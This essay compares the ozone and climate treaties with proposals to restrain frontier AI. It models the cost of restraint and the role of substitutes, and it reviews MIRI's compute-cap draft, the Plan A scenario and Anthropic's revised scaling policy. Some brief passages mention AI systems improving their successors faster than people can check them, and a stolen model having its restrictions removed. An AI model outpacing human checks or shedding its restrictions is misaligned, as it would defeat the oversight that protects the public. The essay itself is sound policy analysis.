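# The cost of restraint and the availability of substitutes in ozone, climate and AI cooperation

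## The claim about ozone, climate and AI, and the background it needs

The cost of restraint is what a state or company gives up by not doing something it could do, after allowing for its best remaining alternative and the expense of switching. A substitute is an alternative that does much of the same job without the hazard. A familiar explanation of ozone and climate policy relies on both ideas. It holds that governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987 because industry had cheap replacements for the chemicals destroying it, and that they have struggled to limit climate change since the 1990s because nothing comparably cheap could replace coal, oil and gas. By the same reasoning, the outlook for artificial intelligence is gloomy, because a state that held back from building the most capable AI models would give up a great deal and might find nothing to replace them.

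The popular version of the contrast considers only costs, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also considers benefits in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He argues that decisions in Washington largely determined the outcome of both the ozone treaty and the first climate treaty with binding targets, and that American officials decided by weighing what each treaty would cost their country against what it would bring. Substitutes matter in this account because they lowered costs, but the benefits matter as much. Officials expected the ozone treaty to prevent millions of American deaths from skin cancer at a cost of about $21 billion, while influential estimates put the climate treaty's cost to the United States far above the country's expected gains.

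### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were first used as refrigerants because, unlike the alternatives of the time, they did not catch fire or poison people. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and foam, as cleaning solvents for electronics and, most of all, as the propellant in aerosol cans. Halons, a related family of chemicals, were used to put out fires.

CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the molecules break up there and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a chain reaction without being used up. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last a century or longer, so the damage is slow to undo. In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between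 1957 and 1984.

More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had wanted a cut of 95 per cent, while the European Community had wanted a freeze. Under the Montreal Protocol, as Sunstein recounts, industrial countries agreed to halve their CFCs by 1998 and to freeze the three main halons from 1992. Developing countries, which used little, could increase their consumption up to a set level for ten years before their cuts began. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join.

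Members made the terms much stricter at later meetings. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000, and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the CFC deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996, set a 1994 deadline for ending halons, and put the first limits on HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that had begun to replace CFCs. By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 nations had ratified the protocol and world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent.

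### The climate treaties

Carbon dioxide, the main gas behind climate change, comes mostly from burning coal, oil and gas in power stations, engines, furnaces and boilers throughout the economy. In 1992 more than 180 nations signed a framework convention on climate change. It committed them to the general aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but set no numerical limits because the United States had resisted them.

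The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 introduced numerical targets. Industrial countries were to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. The European Union was to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 per cent and Japan by 6 per cent. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia, Iceland and Norway could emit more than they had in 1990. Countries could trade their allowances. China, India and other developing countries took on no limits, and the protocol contained no trade sanctions like those in the Montreal Protocol.

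In 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate resolved without a dissenting vote that the country should not join any climate agreement that would harm its economy, or that set commitments for developed countries but not for developing countries over the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, and it came into force without the United States in 2005.

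The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but it lets each government, rich or poor, choose its own contribution. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress. The agreement does not legally oblige them to meet their pledges.

### Two proposals for restraining AI

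No treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the training of stronger ones. What a state would give up therefore depends on the terms proposed, and two groups have proposed detailed terms. Both would regulate AI through compute, the computing power that developers use to train models and run them for customers. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide.

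The stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) calls for a halt to progress toward superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement includes a compute cap, an agreed limit on the compute anyone may use to train one model, and sets it at 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and supervision, and smaller runs would remain unrestricted. The cap is low enough that repeating the training run of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, would break the agreement, since that run took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

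A cap alone would weaken over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, roughly threefold each year by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10^24 operations today would fit under the ceiling in two years. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

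People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt has no fixed end and might last decades. One possible condition for lifting it is a record of several years' success at alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council, but the draft is meant to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next contender would need perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused but enforced nothing on others. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and possibly, in the end, action to disrupt their projects.

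The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have. Above all, Plan A forbids an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than anyone can check them.

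The deal begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world suspending new training during negotiations. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", the plan's term for requiring frontier companies to publish how they train their models, though not the weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Next, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, inspectors from each side audit the other's data centres, and the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability together (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*). In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and put AI systems of that level to work on alignment. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely, as Kokotajlo explains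 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

This scenario allows much more than the MIRI draft does. Companies keep training and selling models, and new data centres are built. Countries agree to limit how fast they add chips and robots, but output still grows by more than 80 per cent a year. The United States and China start the arrangement, which later includes every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies. To discourage anyone from leaving, the two powers place their new data centres where the other could seize or destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

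The two plans require different sacrifices. A state that joined the MIRI agreement would forgo stronger general-purpose models altogether, possibly for a generation. Under Plan A, it would get most of them later, but would lose its secrets and any lead over its rivals. This comparison is rough because Plan A leaves open what governments would ban along the way. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to forbid it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they settle. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments would hesitate to sign without a procedure for settling such disputes. A reply from the plan's side says that the writers debated how much structure to impose and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. The objection matters here because a government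 cannot work out what it would give up until it knows how bans will be decided.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. American rhetoric has moved since then, but unevenly, and it is still some way from accepting a ceiling on training. When Plan A came out, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a Trump administration that had only just come round to the idea of AI safety. In early November 2026 the president said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

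China has spoken more warmly of international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, to share governance and widen access to the technology, but the proposal set no limit on training. Whether China would want such a limit depends partly on how it sees its position in the race. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's view that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. The critique of the plan puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a rising power, ahead in batteries, robots and electricity, will think it needs a tie. Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

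### The argument in steps

Written out, the pessimistic case about AI has five premises. Different evidence bears on each.

1. *Cheap substitutes made it cheap to give up CFCs.* The relevant facts are which replacements chemical companies could sell before September 1987 and at what price, and which uses of CFCs had no good replacement.
2. *Cheap restraint produced the ozone agreement.* Here the negotiating record counts: when DuPont and other producers changed their position, when governments did, and how much the expected health benefits moved them.
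3. *Costly abatement blocked agreement on climate.* Abatement means cutting emissions. The cost estimates in circulation around 1997 bear on this, and so does the Senate's other complaint, that China and India had no targets. Solar power, wind power and batteries have since become much cheaper, which allows a further check, because cooperation should have grown easier if cost was the obstacle.
4. *Restraining frontier AI means forgoing large benefits.* Economic forecasts, measurements of what AI already adds to output, and military uses all come in here. Some of the value is positional: it consists only in being ahead of a rival, and it vanishes if both hold back equally.
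5. *Nothing can replace those benefits.* The candidates are safer designs, including systems that assist a person instead of acting alone, and the existing or smaller models that the MIRI draft would leave in use.

Therefore, the argument concludes, cooperation on AI will be harder than cooperation on climate.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions that the premises do not include. The first is that the governments concerned see the benefits of AI as larger than what they stood to lose by cutting emissions. The second is a general rule that the cost of restraint decides whether states cooperate, and the only evidence given for it here is one success, on ozone, and one disappointment, on climate. Sunstein, who also puts national costs near the centre of his explanation, warns that the two protocols are "only two data points".

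## What the cost of restraint is and how it bears on cooperation

The cost of restraint is the value a country forgoes, minus the value of the best permitted alternative, plus the cost of switching. Suppose a banned chemical is worth 10 units a year to a country, the best permitted chemical would be worth 6, and converting the factories costs the equivalent of 1 a year. The cost of restraint is then 10 − 6 + 1, or 5 units a year. The harm that the ban prevents counts separately, as a benefit.

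The gross value, 10 in this case, overstates what a country gives up. Countries that stopped using CFCs still had refrigerators, and a country that joined MIRI's proposed halt would lose only the extra value of AI models stronger than today's.

Governments decide whether to sign a treaty based on the cost they expect, which may differ from the actual cost. The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023) argues in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that the costs of the Montreal Protocol were "expected to be low", but that companies still had to do the research that made them low. In 1987 industry could make the first cuts by recycling CFCs and using less of them, but a complete phase-out in refrigeration and air conditioning required new molecules, whose price was very uncertain. A low final cost is therefore weak evidence of what negotiators expected.

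People usually lose less by delaying a technology than by giving it up permanently. If a technology would bring the same benefit every year forever, and people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, a ten-year delay like Plan A's loses about a quarter of its present value. A halt of thirty years, roughly a generation, loses about three-fifths. A temporary pause can still do lasting damage to a state if a rival uses the time to get ahead.

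National totals also don't show how the cost is divided among companies. In 1986 DuPont supplied about half of the American market for CFCs, but by Dugoua's figures they brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue. The same restrictions on CFCs could have ruined a company that made nothing else. Politicians notice such concentrated losses, and the economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a trade dispute decided by the threat of them. When the European Union prepared to retaliate against American steel tariffs in 2003, it targeted politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground in the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

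Finally, the cost of restraint to a state depends on what its rivals do. If one country cuts its emissions alone, carbon-intensive industries tend to move to countries that have not, so the country loses business and global emissions fall by less than its own. In February 2007 the European Union set a target of cutting emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020, and offered to cut them by 30 per cent if the United States and other industrial countries did the same. Europe had made conditional offers before, as Barrett recounts, proposing a carbon and energy tax in 1992 and a 15 per cent cut in 1997. The other rich countries turned both down.

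### Two states and one decision

A simple example shows how unilateral and joint costs lead to different decisions. It has the same form as the model for any number of countries in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Two identical states face a common hazard, and each decides whether to restrain itself. Each state that does so gives both states a benefit, b, of 3 and bears a cost, c, that the other does not share. If neither restrains itself, both get 0.

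| Cost of restraint (c) | Payoff from restraining alone | Payoff from holding out while the other restrains | Payoff to each if both restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

When the cost of restraint, c, is 2, each state restrains itself regardless of what the other does, so they need no treaty. When c is 5, each would gain 1 if both restrained themselves, but each does better by holding out whatever the other does, so both hold out and gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 7, both states are worse off even if they restrain themselves together, and no treaty can help unless the benefits rise or the costs fall.

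The dividing lines for c, the cost of restraint, are b and 2b, or 3 and 6. A substitute matters because it can move c across them. In the chemical example, c is 7 if the permitted chemical is worth 4, 5 if it is worth 6, and 2 if it is worth 9. Improving the chemical from 4 to 6 makes a treaty worth having because c falls below 2b, and improving it to 9 makes the treaty unnecessary because c falls below b.

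When states are rivals, one that restrains alone may also lose positional value, such as market share or a military edge, to the other. If it loses an amount p and its rival gains the same amount, the lone restrainer gets b − c − p and the rival gets b + p, while the payoff from joint restraint is still 2b − c. A state will therefore restrain alone only if c + p is less than b.

When c and p are both 2, neither state will restrain alone any longer, although each would still gain 4 if both did. If p is 4, neither will restrain alone even if a perfect substitute reduces c to zero. A substitute can remove that obstacle only if it also preserves the restrainer's position relative to its rival. How much this matters for proposals to restrain AI depends on the size of p, which is disputed.

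### When the decision recurs

States that meet the same choice year after year can make their restraint conditional. Suppose each promises to restrain for as long as the other does, and to abandon restraint for ever if the other cheats once. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit that arrives a round later. A state that keeps its promise receives 2b − c in every round, which is worth (2b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat receives b + p once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise pays if

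(2b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b + p,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (c + p − b)/(b + p).

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating for one round, and the denominator is how far its payoff then falls once restraint has collapsed. Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives the same condition for any number of countries.

With b at 3, c at 5 and no positional transfer (p = 0), δ must be at least 2/3. Raising p to 2 increases this minimum to 4/5, while keeping p at zero and lowering c to 4 with a better substitute reduces it to 1/3. A substitute can therefore make cooperation much easier to sustain without moving c across either of the lines in the one-off game. As p grows, the minimum δ rises towards 1, although the gain from joint restraint stays the same.

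The length of a round matters as much as patience, because a round is how long a state can cheat before the other notices and responds. If governments value a gain a year away at 95 per cent of the same gain today, the agreement with c at 5 survives a lag of seven years when there is no positional transfer, but only four years when the transfer, p, is 2. Inspection that shortens the lag can therefore offset some of the effect of rivalry.

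These results rest on strong assumptions. The states are identical, restraint is all or nothing, the payoffs never change, and the game has no known end. Each state sees what the other did before it chooses again. The results also assume that a state that cheats can still be punished after a one-round head start, which may be the least safe assumption for a technology that could bring a decisive military lead.

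The threat must also be believable, and a threat to end cooperation permanently is suspect because, once one state had cheated, both would do better by forgiving and starting again. Barrett proposes a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which a state that has cheated for one round restrains alone for one round, and then both resume. With c at 5 and no positional transfer, the punisher earns 3 in that round, against 1 from resuming at once, so it gains by carrying out the punishment. In the two-state example, this strategy needs the same discount factor as permanent reversion.

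### Anthropic's decision on pausing

The AI company Anthropic has had to decide how far to restrain itself when other companies may not. In September 2023 it published a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models grew more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter unilaterally.

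Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

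Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests had not shown clearly whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models looked very hard for one company to provide. For example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had called the highest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

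Less costly safeguards had not raised the same problem. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it later judged that it had done so alone at reasonable cost. In the terms of the two-state example, c was low enough for one company to bear. A lone pause would make p large, because competitors would gain business and influence, and it would reduce the danger only a little, because they would continue to create it. In the example, a state that restrains itself alone always does some good, whereas Anthropic thinks a lone pause could leave the world less safe.

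Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. A clear lead and matching safeguards both reduce what a company loses to its rivals by waiting, so both promises fit the logic of p. Anthropic's July 2026 revision kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

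The case is better evidence about expectations than about costs. Anthropic had a commercial interest in looser rules, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Nobody has measured what a lone pause would have cost it. Ambiguous tests, the first reason it gave, would also hamper a joint pause. Commenters in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagreed over whether the original policy had promised to pause regardless of what competitors did, so there is even some doubt about how much Anthropic gave up.

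### Treaties with many members

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only if all of them have strong safeguards, a condition that is harder to meet the more competitors there are. States can also find it harder to cooperate as their number grows. Suppose a third identical state joins the example, with b at 3, c at 5 and no positional transfer. Each state now gains 4 if all three restrain. If one cheats and then offers to restrain alone for a round as its penalty, the other two would earn 3 each by punishing it and 4 each by letting it off. They will let it off, and a state tempted to cheat can foresee this. Three states therefore cannot sustain the full cooperation that two could.

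Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines how much a treaty can achieve when no outside authority can enforce it. He counts a treaty as stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In his model, members choose the cuts that maximise their combined gain, while each outsider chooses the cuts that maximise its own.

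The report for the FAO works through a case with ten identical countries. Acting separately, each cuts its pollution by 40 units and has a net benefit of 3,800. If all ten cooperated, each would cut 400 units and receive 20,000. But only three countries join the treaty. Those three cut 120 units each and receive 4,600, while the seven outsiders still cut 40 and receive 6,200. An outsider that joined would receive only 5,600, so none does. The treaty secures about 12 per cent of the gain available from full cooperation.

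Membership stalls because the only credible penalty for leaving is mild. When a country leaves, the remaining members cut their pollution a little less, because that is now in their own interest, and the leaver suffers slightly from the extra pollution. In a large group, that loss is small compared with the money the leaver saves. Other assumptions about costs and benefits produce treaties of any size, from no members to every country. But Barrett found that when many countries share a problem, most sign only if full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve separately.

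In his repeated version of the model, when the cost of cutting one unit of pollution falls from 0.99 to 0.65, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation rises from 67 countries to 102. But the gain from cooperating falls by more than half, because countries would make more of the cuts anyway when the cost is lower. The model's payoffs imply that a hundred countries acting separately would make about 1 per cent of the full-cooperation cuts at the higher cost and about 35 per cent at the lower one.

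Gains can also be small for the opposite reason, because the benefits of joint action barely exceed its cost. In one of Barrett's 1998 examples, each of 150 states bears a cost of 149 if it restrains and receives a benefit of 1 from every state that restrains, including itself. If all of them restrain, each has a net gain of just 1. They can sustain this because if one state left, the other 149 would gain nothing by continuing. At least in theory, then, a high cost does not rule out a treaty that every state joins.

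Barrett warns that these are special models and might give different answers if their assumptions changed. Real countries differ in size and wealth. They can pay one another to join, or they can restrict trade with those that stay out. Dugoua considers what happens if the cost of restraint falls as countries gain experience. Still, the models give reason to be cautious about judging a treaty's success by how many countries sign it.

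### Easy problems and effective treaties

A treaty can have many members and a good record of compliance either because it made states do much that they would not otherwise have done, or because the problem was easy, meaning that states would have solved most of it separately. This makes the two cases easy to confuse.

The climate treaties offer several examples of compliance without much effect. Barrett describes compliance with the 1992 framework convention, which required no cuts, as perfect. His *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties* (2008) predicted that China and Russia would both comply with the Kyoto Protocol because it demanded no real cuts from either. After the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan insisted on more credit for carbon absorbed by forests and other sinks before they would ratify. The extra credit secured their participation but made the cuts smaller. Barrett's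 *International Cooperation and the International Commons* points out that countries can free-ride inside a treaty as well as outside it, by agreeing that everyone will do too little. He therefore asks for wide participation, compliance and deep cuts all at once.

Deep cuts are also weak evidence that a treaty worked if states would have made them anyway. Barrett thinks this applies to much of the success on ozone, because the benefits of banning the chemicals were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. On this view, the treaty's main contribution was to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

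The history fits this account imperfectly. The European Community went to Montreal wanting only a freeze, even though, on this account, its governments would have gained from a unilateral ban. Dugoua adds that the restrictions countries imposed before 1987 cost them almost nothing, because they covered uses such as aerosol sprays that already had cheap alternatives. She considers the treaty's main success to be the complete bans of 1990 and 1992, which had looked too expensive when negotiators met in Montreal.

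## What counts as a substitute

In the chemical example, the cost of restraint fell from 7 to 2 as the permitted chemical improved. Real alternatives vary in more ways than a single number can show. One may do the job well but arrive ten years late, and another may exist only in countries that refuse to share it. Five tests separate these failings:

- *Service.* The alternative does much of what people wanted from the original.
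- *Hazard.* It removes the danger that the restraint is meant to remove, and brings in no other danger of similar size.
- *Cost.* What the actor still gives up after switching is small enough to bear. In the two-state example, that means less than b for a state acting alone and less than 2b for two acting together.
- *Timing.* It is ready when the restraint begins.
- *Access.* Those who must restrain themselves can get it.

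Members of the Montreal Protocol adopted a similar standard in 1992 to decide which uses of the banned chemicals could continue. Under the UN Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and there are no "available technically and economically feasible alternatives or substitutes" that are acceptable for health and the environment. The members applied this standard to each use separately, because a chemical can be much harder to replace in some products than in others.

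### Four replacements

| Replacement | Service | Hazard | Cost | Timing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump sprays for CFC aerosols | Yes, for cosmetics | Removed | Cheaper | Ready | Wide |
| Natural gas for coal | Yes | Partly removed | Varies with local prices | Ready | Needs pipelines or import terminals |
| Nuclear deterrence for biological weapons | Mostly | Another danger in its place | Already paid for | Ready | Nuclear-armed states |
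| Computer simulation for nuclear tests | Yes, for proven designs | Depends on the hazard meant | Billions of dollars | Took years to build | Advanced nuclear states |

Hairspray, deodorant and similar aerosols made up about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021). Pump sprays, sticks and roll-ons did the same job without CFCs, and North American companies had dropped CFCs from nearly all such products by 1978. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch away from CFCs.

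Most of Europe continued to use CFCs in aerosols. European aerosol companies denied that alternatives were available, even though the European aerosols sold in the United States no longer contained CFCs. In 1987 aerosols still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does. Governments may therefore still have to get companies to use a substitute that passes all five tests.

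Natural gas may not pass the hazard test. A gas-fired power station emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as a coal-fired one for the same electricity, but natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it leaks on the way to the power station. Methane warms the planet much more strongly than carbon dioxide until it breaks down. Gordon, Reuland and colleagues calculate in *Evaluating net life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions intensities from gas and coal* (2023) that gas loses its whole climate advantage over coal if about 4.7 per cent of the methane leaks, counting the warming over 20 years, or 7.6 per cent, counting it over 100 years.

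The International Energy Agency estimates that liquefied natural gas (LNG), which has to be chilled and shipped, causes on average 25 per cent less warming than coal over its life cycle, according to Energize's *Report shows LNG supply chain emissions could be cut by 60%*. The agency adds that "comparing LNG only to coal sets the bar too low". Whether gas counts as a substitute depends on the aim of the restraint. Replacing coal with gas could help a country meet a target of cutting emissions by a fifth. But carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so stopping warming requires cutting net emissions to about zero, and a new gas plant may keep emitting for decades.

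Nuclear deterrence took over the military function of biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, less than a month after officials discussed the arguments at a White House meeting. *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the National Security Council's minutes, records that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked why the country would need biological weapons if it used nuclear ones. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted. He also warned that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave the United States without a match for a strong Soviet biological capability. Nuclear weapons could therefore serve as a substitute only as long as no other treaty restricted them.

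National Security Council staff had written in a summary for the meeting that lethal biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear exchange. But they also called the weapons unreliable, hard to control and slow to take effect, so the weapons were worth little even without a substitute. It is therefore hard to tell how much having a substitute made them easier to renounce.

When the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons instead, it removed the danger of an American biological attack running out of control, but it kept weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. This decision did not create the nuclear danger, but it gave the United States another reason to keep its nuclear arsenal.

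Access to the American substitute, nuclear weapons, was a bigger problem. Everyone at the meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and the staff summary judged that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents. Most of the states that a worldwide ban would have to cover therefore lacked the substitute, and giving it to them would have meant nuclear proliferation. Having nuclear weapons also did not ensure restraint, since the Soviet Union had a vast nuclear arsenal but joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

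Access is also a problem with simulation as a substitute for nuclear testing, because simulations rely on measurements from past explosions. The United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices before it stopped testing in 1992, then spent billions of dollars on supercomputers and laboratory experiments that allow scientists to check ageing warheads without a nuclear explosion. France carried out a final series of six tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to collect such measurements. India had tested only once, in 1974. During the 1996 negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it objected, among other things, that the established nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons by other means. It refused to sign and tested again in 1998.

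India's complaint also bears on the hazard test. Simulation removes the hazard completely if the hazard is radioactive fallout, but only partly if it is the development of better nuclear weapons, because designers can still refine existing ones.

Negotiators can sometimes time a restraint to match when a substitute will be ready. Several countries used much of their methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, for one application that had no replacement. According to C2ES (2016), an American climate policy organisation, the members of the Montreal Protocol postponed assessing those countries' compliance until two years after the treaty's technical panel had found that substitutes were available. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024) proposes a similar approach to AI and synthetic biology, in which governments would speed up protective and substitute technologies and, where necessary,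 delay the dangerous ones.

### A cheaper way to make the same hazard

If a chemist discovered how to make a CFC at half the usual cost, refrigerators would become cheaper. The new process would be a commercial improvement, but it would fail the hazard test because each kilogram of the gas would destroy as much ozone as before.

It also raises the cost of restraint. If the cheaper process raises the net value of the banned chemical in the earlier example from 10 units a year to 12, the cost of restraint rises from 5 to 7. With b at 3, a joint ban that would have benefited both states now leaves both worse off. If the chemist had saved the same 2 units on the permitted chemical instead, the cost of restraint would have fallen to 3.

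Like the cheaper CFC, a method of training an equally dangerous AI model with half the compute is not a substitute, because it lowers the price of the model and raises the cost of giving it up. A smaller model that lacks the dangerous abilities could be a substitute if it does enough of the same work.

The hazard test must also count total harm. A replacement that did a tenth of the damage per kilogram would not reduce total damage if people used ten times as much. A replacement can also remove one hazard while adding to another. HFCs, for example, spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate.

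### Compensation and mitigation

Compensation pays someone for a loss without replacing what they lost. Suppose that, in the two-state example, restraint costs one state 5 and the other 2, and b is still 3. The low-cost state restrains itself whatever the other does. The high-cost state gets 3 by holding out and only 1 by joining in, so it needs a payment of at least 2. The low-cost state gains 3 if the other joins in, so it can afford to pay. A payment of 2.5 leaves both better off, but their combined cost of restraint is still 7. A substitute that cut the high-cost state's cost from 5 to 2 would reduce the total to 4 and make the payment unnecessary.

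Money is also a poor replacement for some services. A hospital that is compensated for losing its refrigerators still needs to keep its vaccines cold, and a government that fears attack may not accept any sum for its weapons. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund mostly avoided this problem because it covered poorer countries' agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes, which helped them pass the access test.

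Here, mitigation means keeping the original activity and making it safer. Climate negotiators use the word more broadly, for any cut in emissions. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, divides mitigation into two kinds. Safety technologies alter the dangerous technology itself, as when a coal plant captures its carbon dioxide. Defensive technologies leave that technology unchanged but limit its harm; his examples are seat belts and airbags. He classes clean energy and the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals separately, as substitutes, because they serve the same purpose with less risk.

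Mitigation may be quicker and cheaper than substitution. In 1987 an international team assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that containing and recycling CFCs would cost less than switching to new chemicals, and could start sooner. By January 1989 engineers had developed recycling equipment that cut emissions from servicing car air conditioners by about half, as Willi and colleagues describe. But the air conditioners still used CFCs, and the other half of those emissions continued.

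Substitution and mitigation can also work together. The International Energy Agency says existing technology could cut emissions from the supply of liquefied natural gas by more than 60 per cent, which would make gas a better partial substitute for coal. Under the 1992 decision on essential uses, where substitution failed, anyone who kept using a banned chemical had to take all economically feasible steps to reduce its use and emissions.

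For AI, defensive mitigation would mean letting people have powerful models while strengthening protection against harmful uses, such as designing a biological weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. Good defences in most domains would still reduce the harm, but they would not replace restraint where defence fails.

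### When the same model can be a tool or an agent

A tool AI assists a person who directs the work, while an agent AI pursues tasks on its own. The same model can often serve as either, so tools may not be a separate substitute if agents are banned. For example, a model can draft a reply for someone to check, or it can run inside a program that lets it send the reply, read the answer and decide what to do next.

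Whether the drafting service counts as a substitute or as mitigation depends on where the hazard lies. If the danger comes from AI systems acting without supervision, a service that only drafts text is a substitute for an agent. If the danger is that a model capable of acting alone exists, and that someone could steal it or remove its restrictions, the service is mitigation, because the developer has kept the hazardous model and limited its use.

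One practical test of a substitute is how much work it would take to bring the hazard back. Nobody can turn a pump spray into a CFC aerosol by changing its settings. At the 1969 meeting, Ronald Spiers of the State Department estimated that the United States, starting from scratch, would need two to three years to go from research to production of biological weapons. Someone with a copy of a capable model might use ordinary software to turn it from an assistant into an agent within a day.

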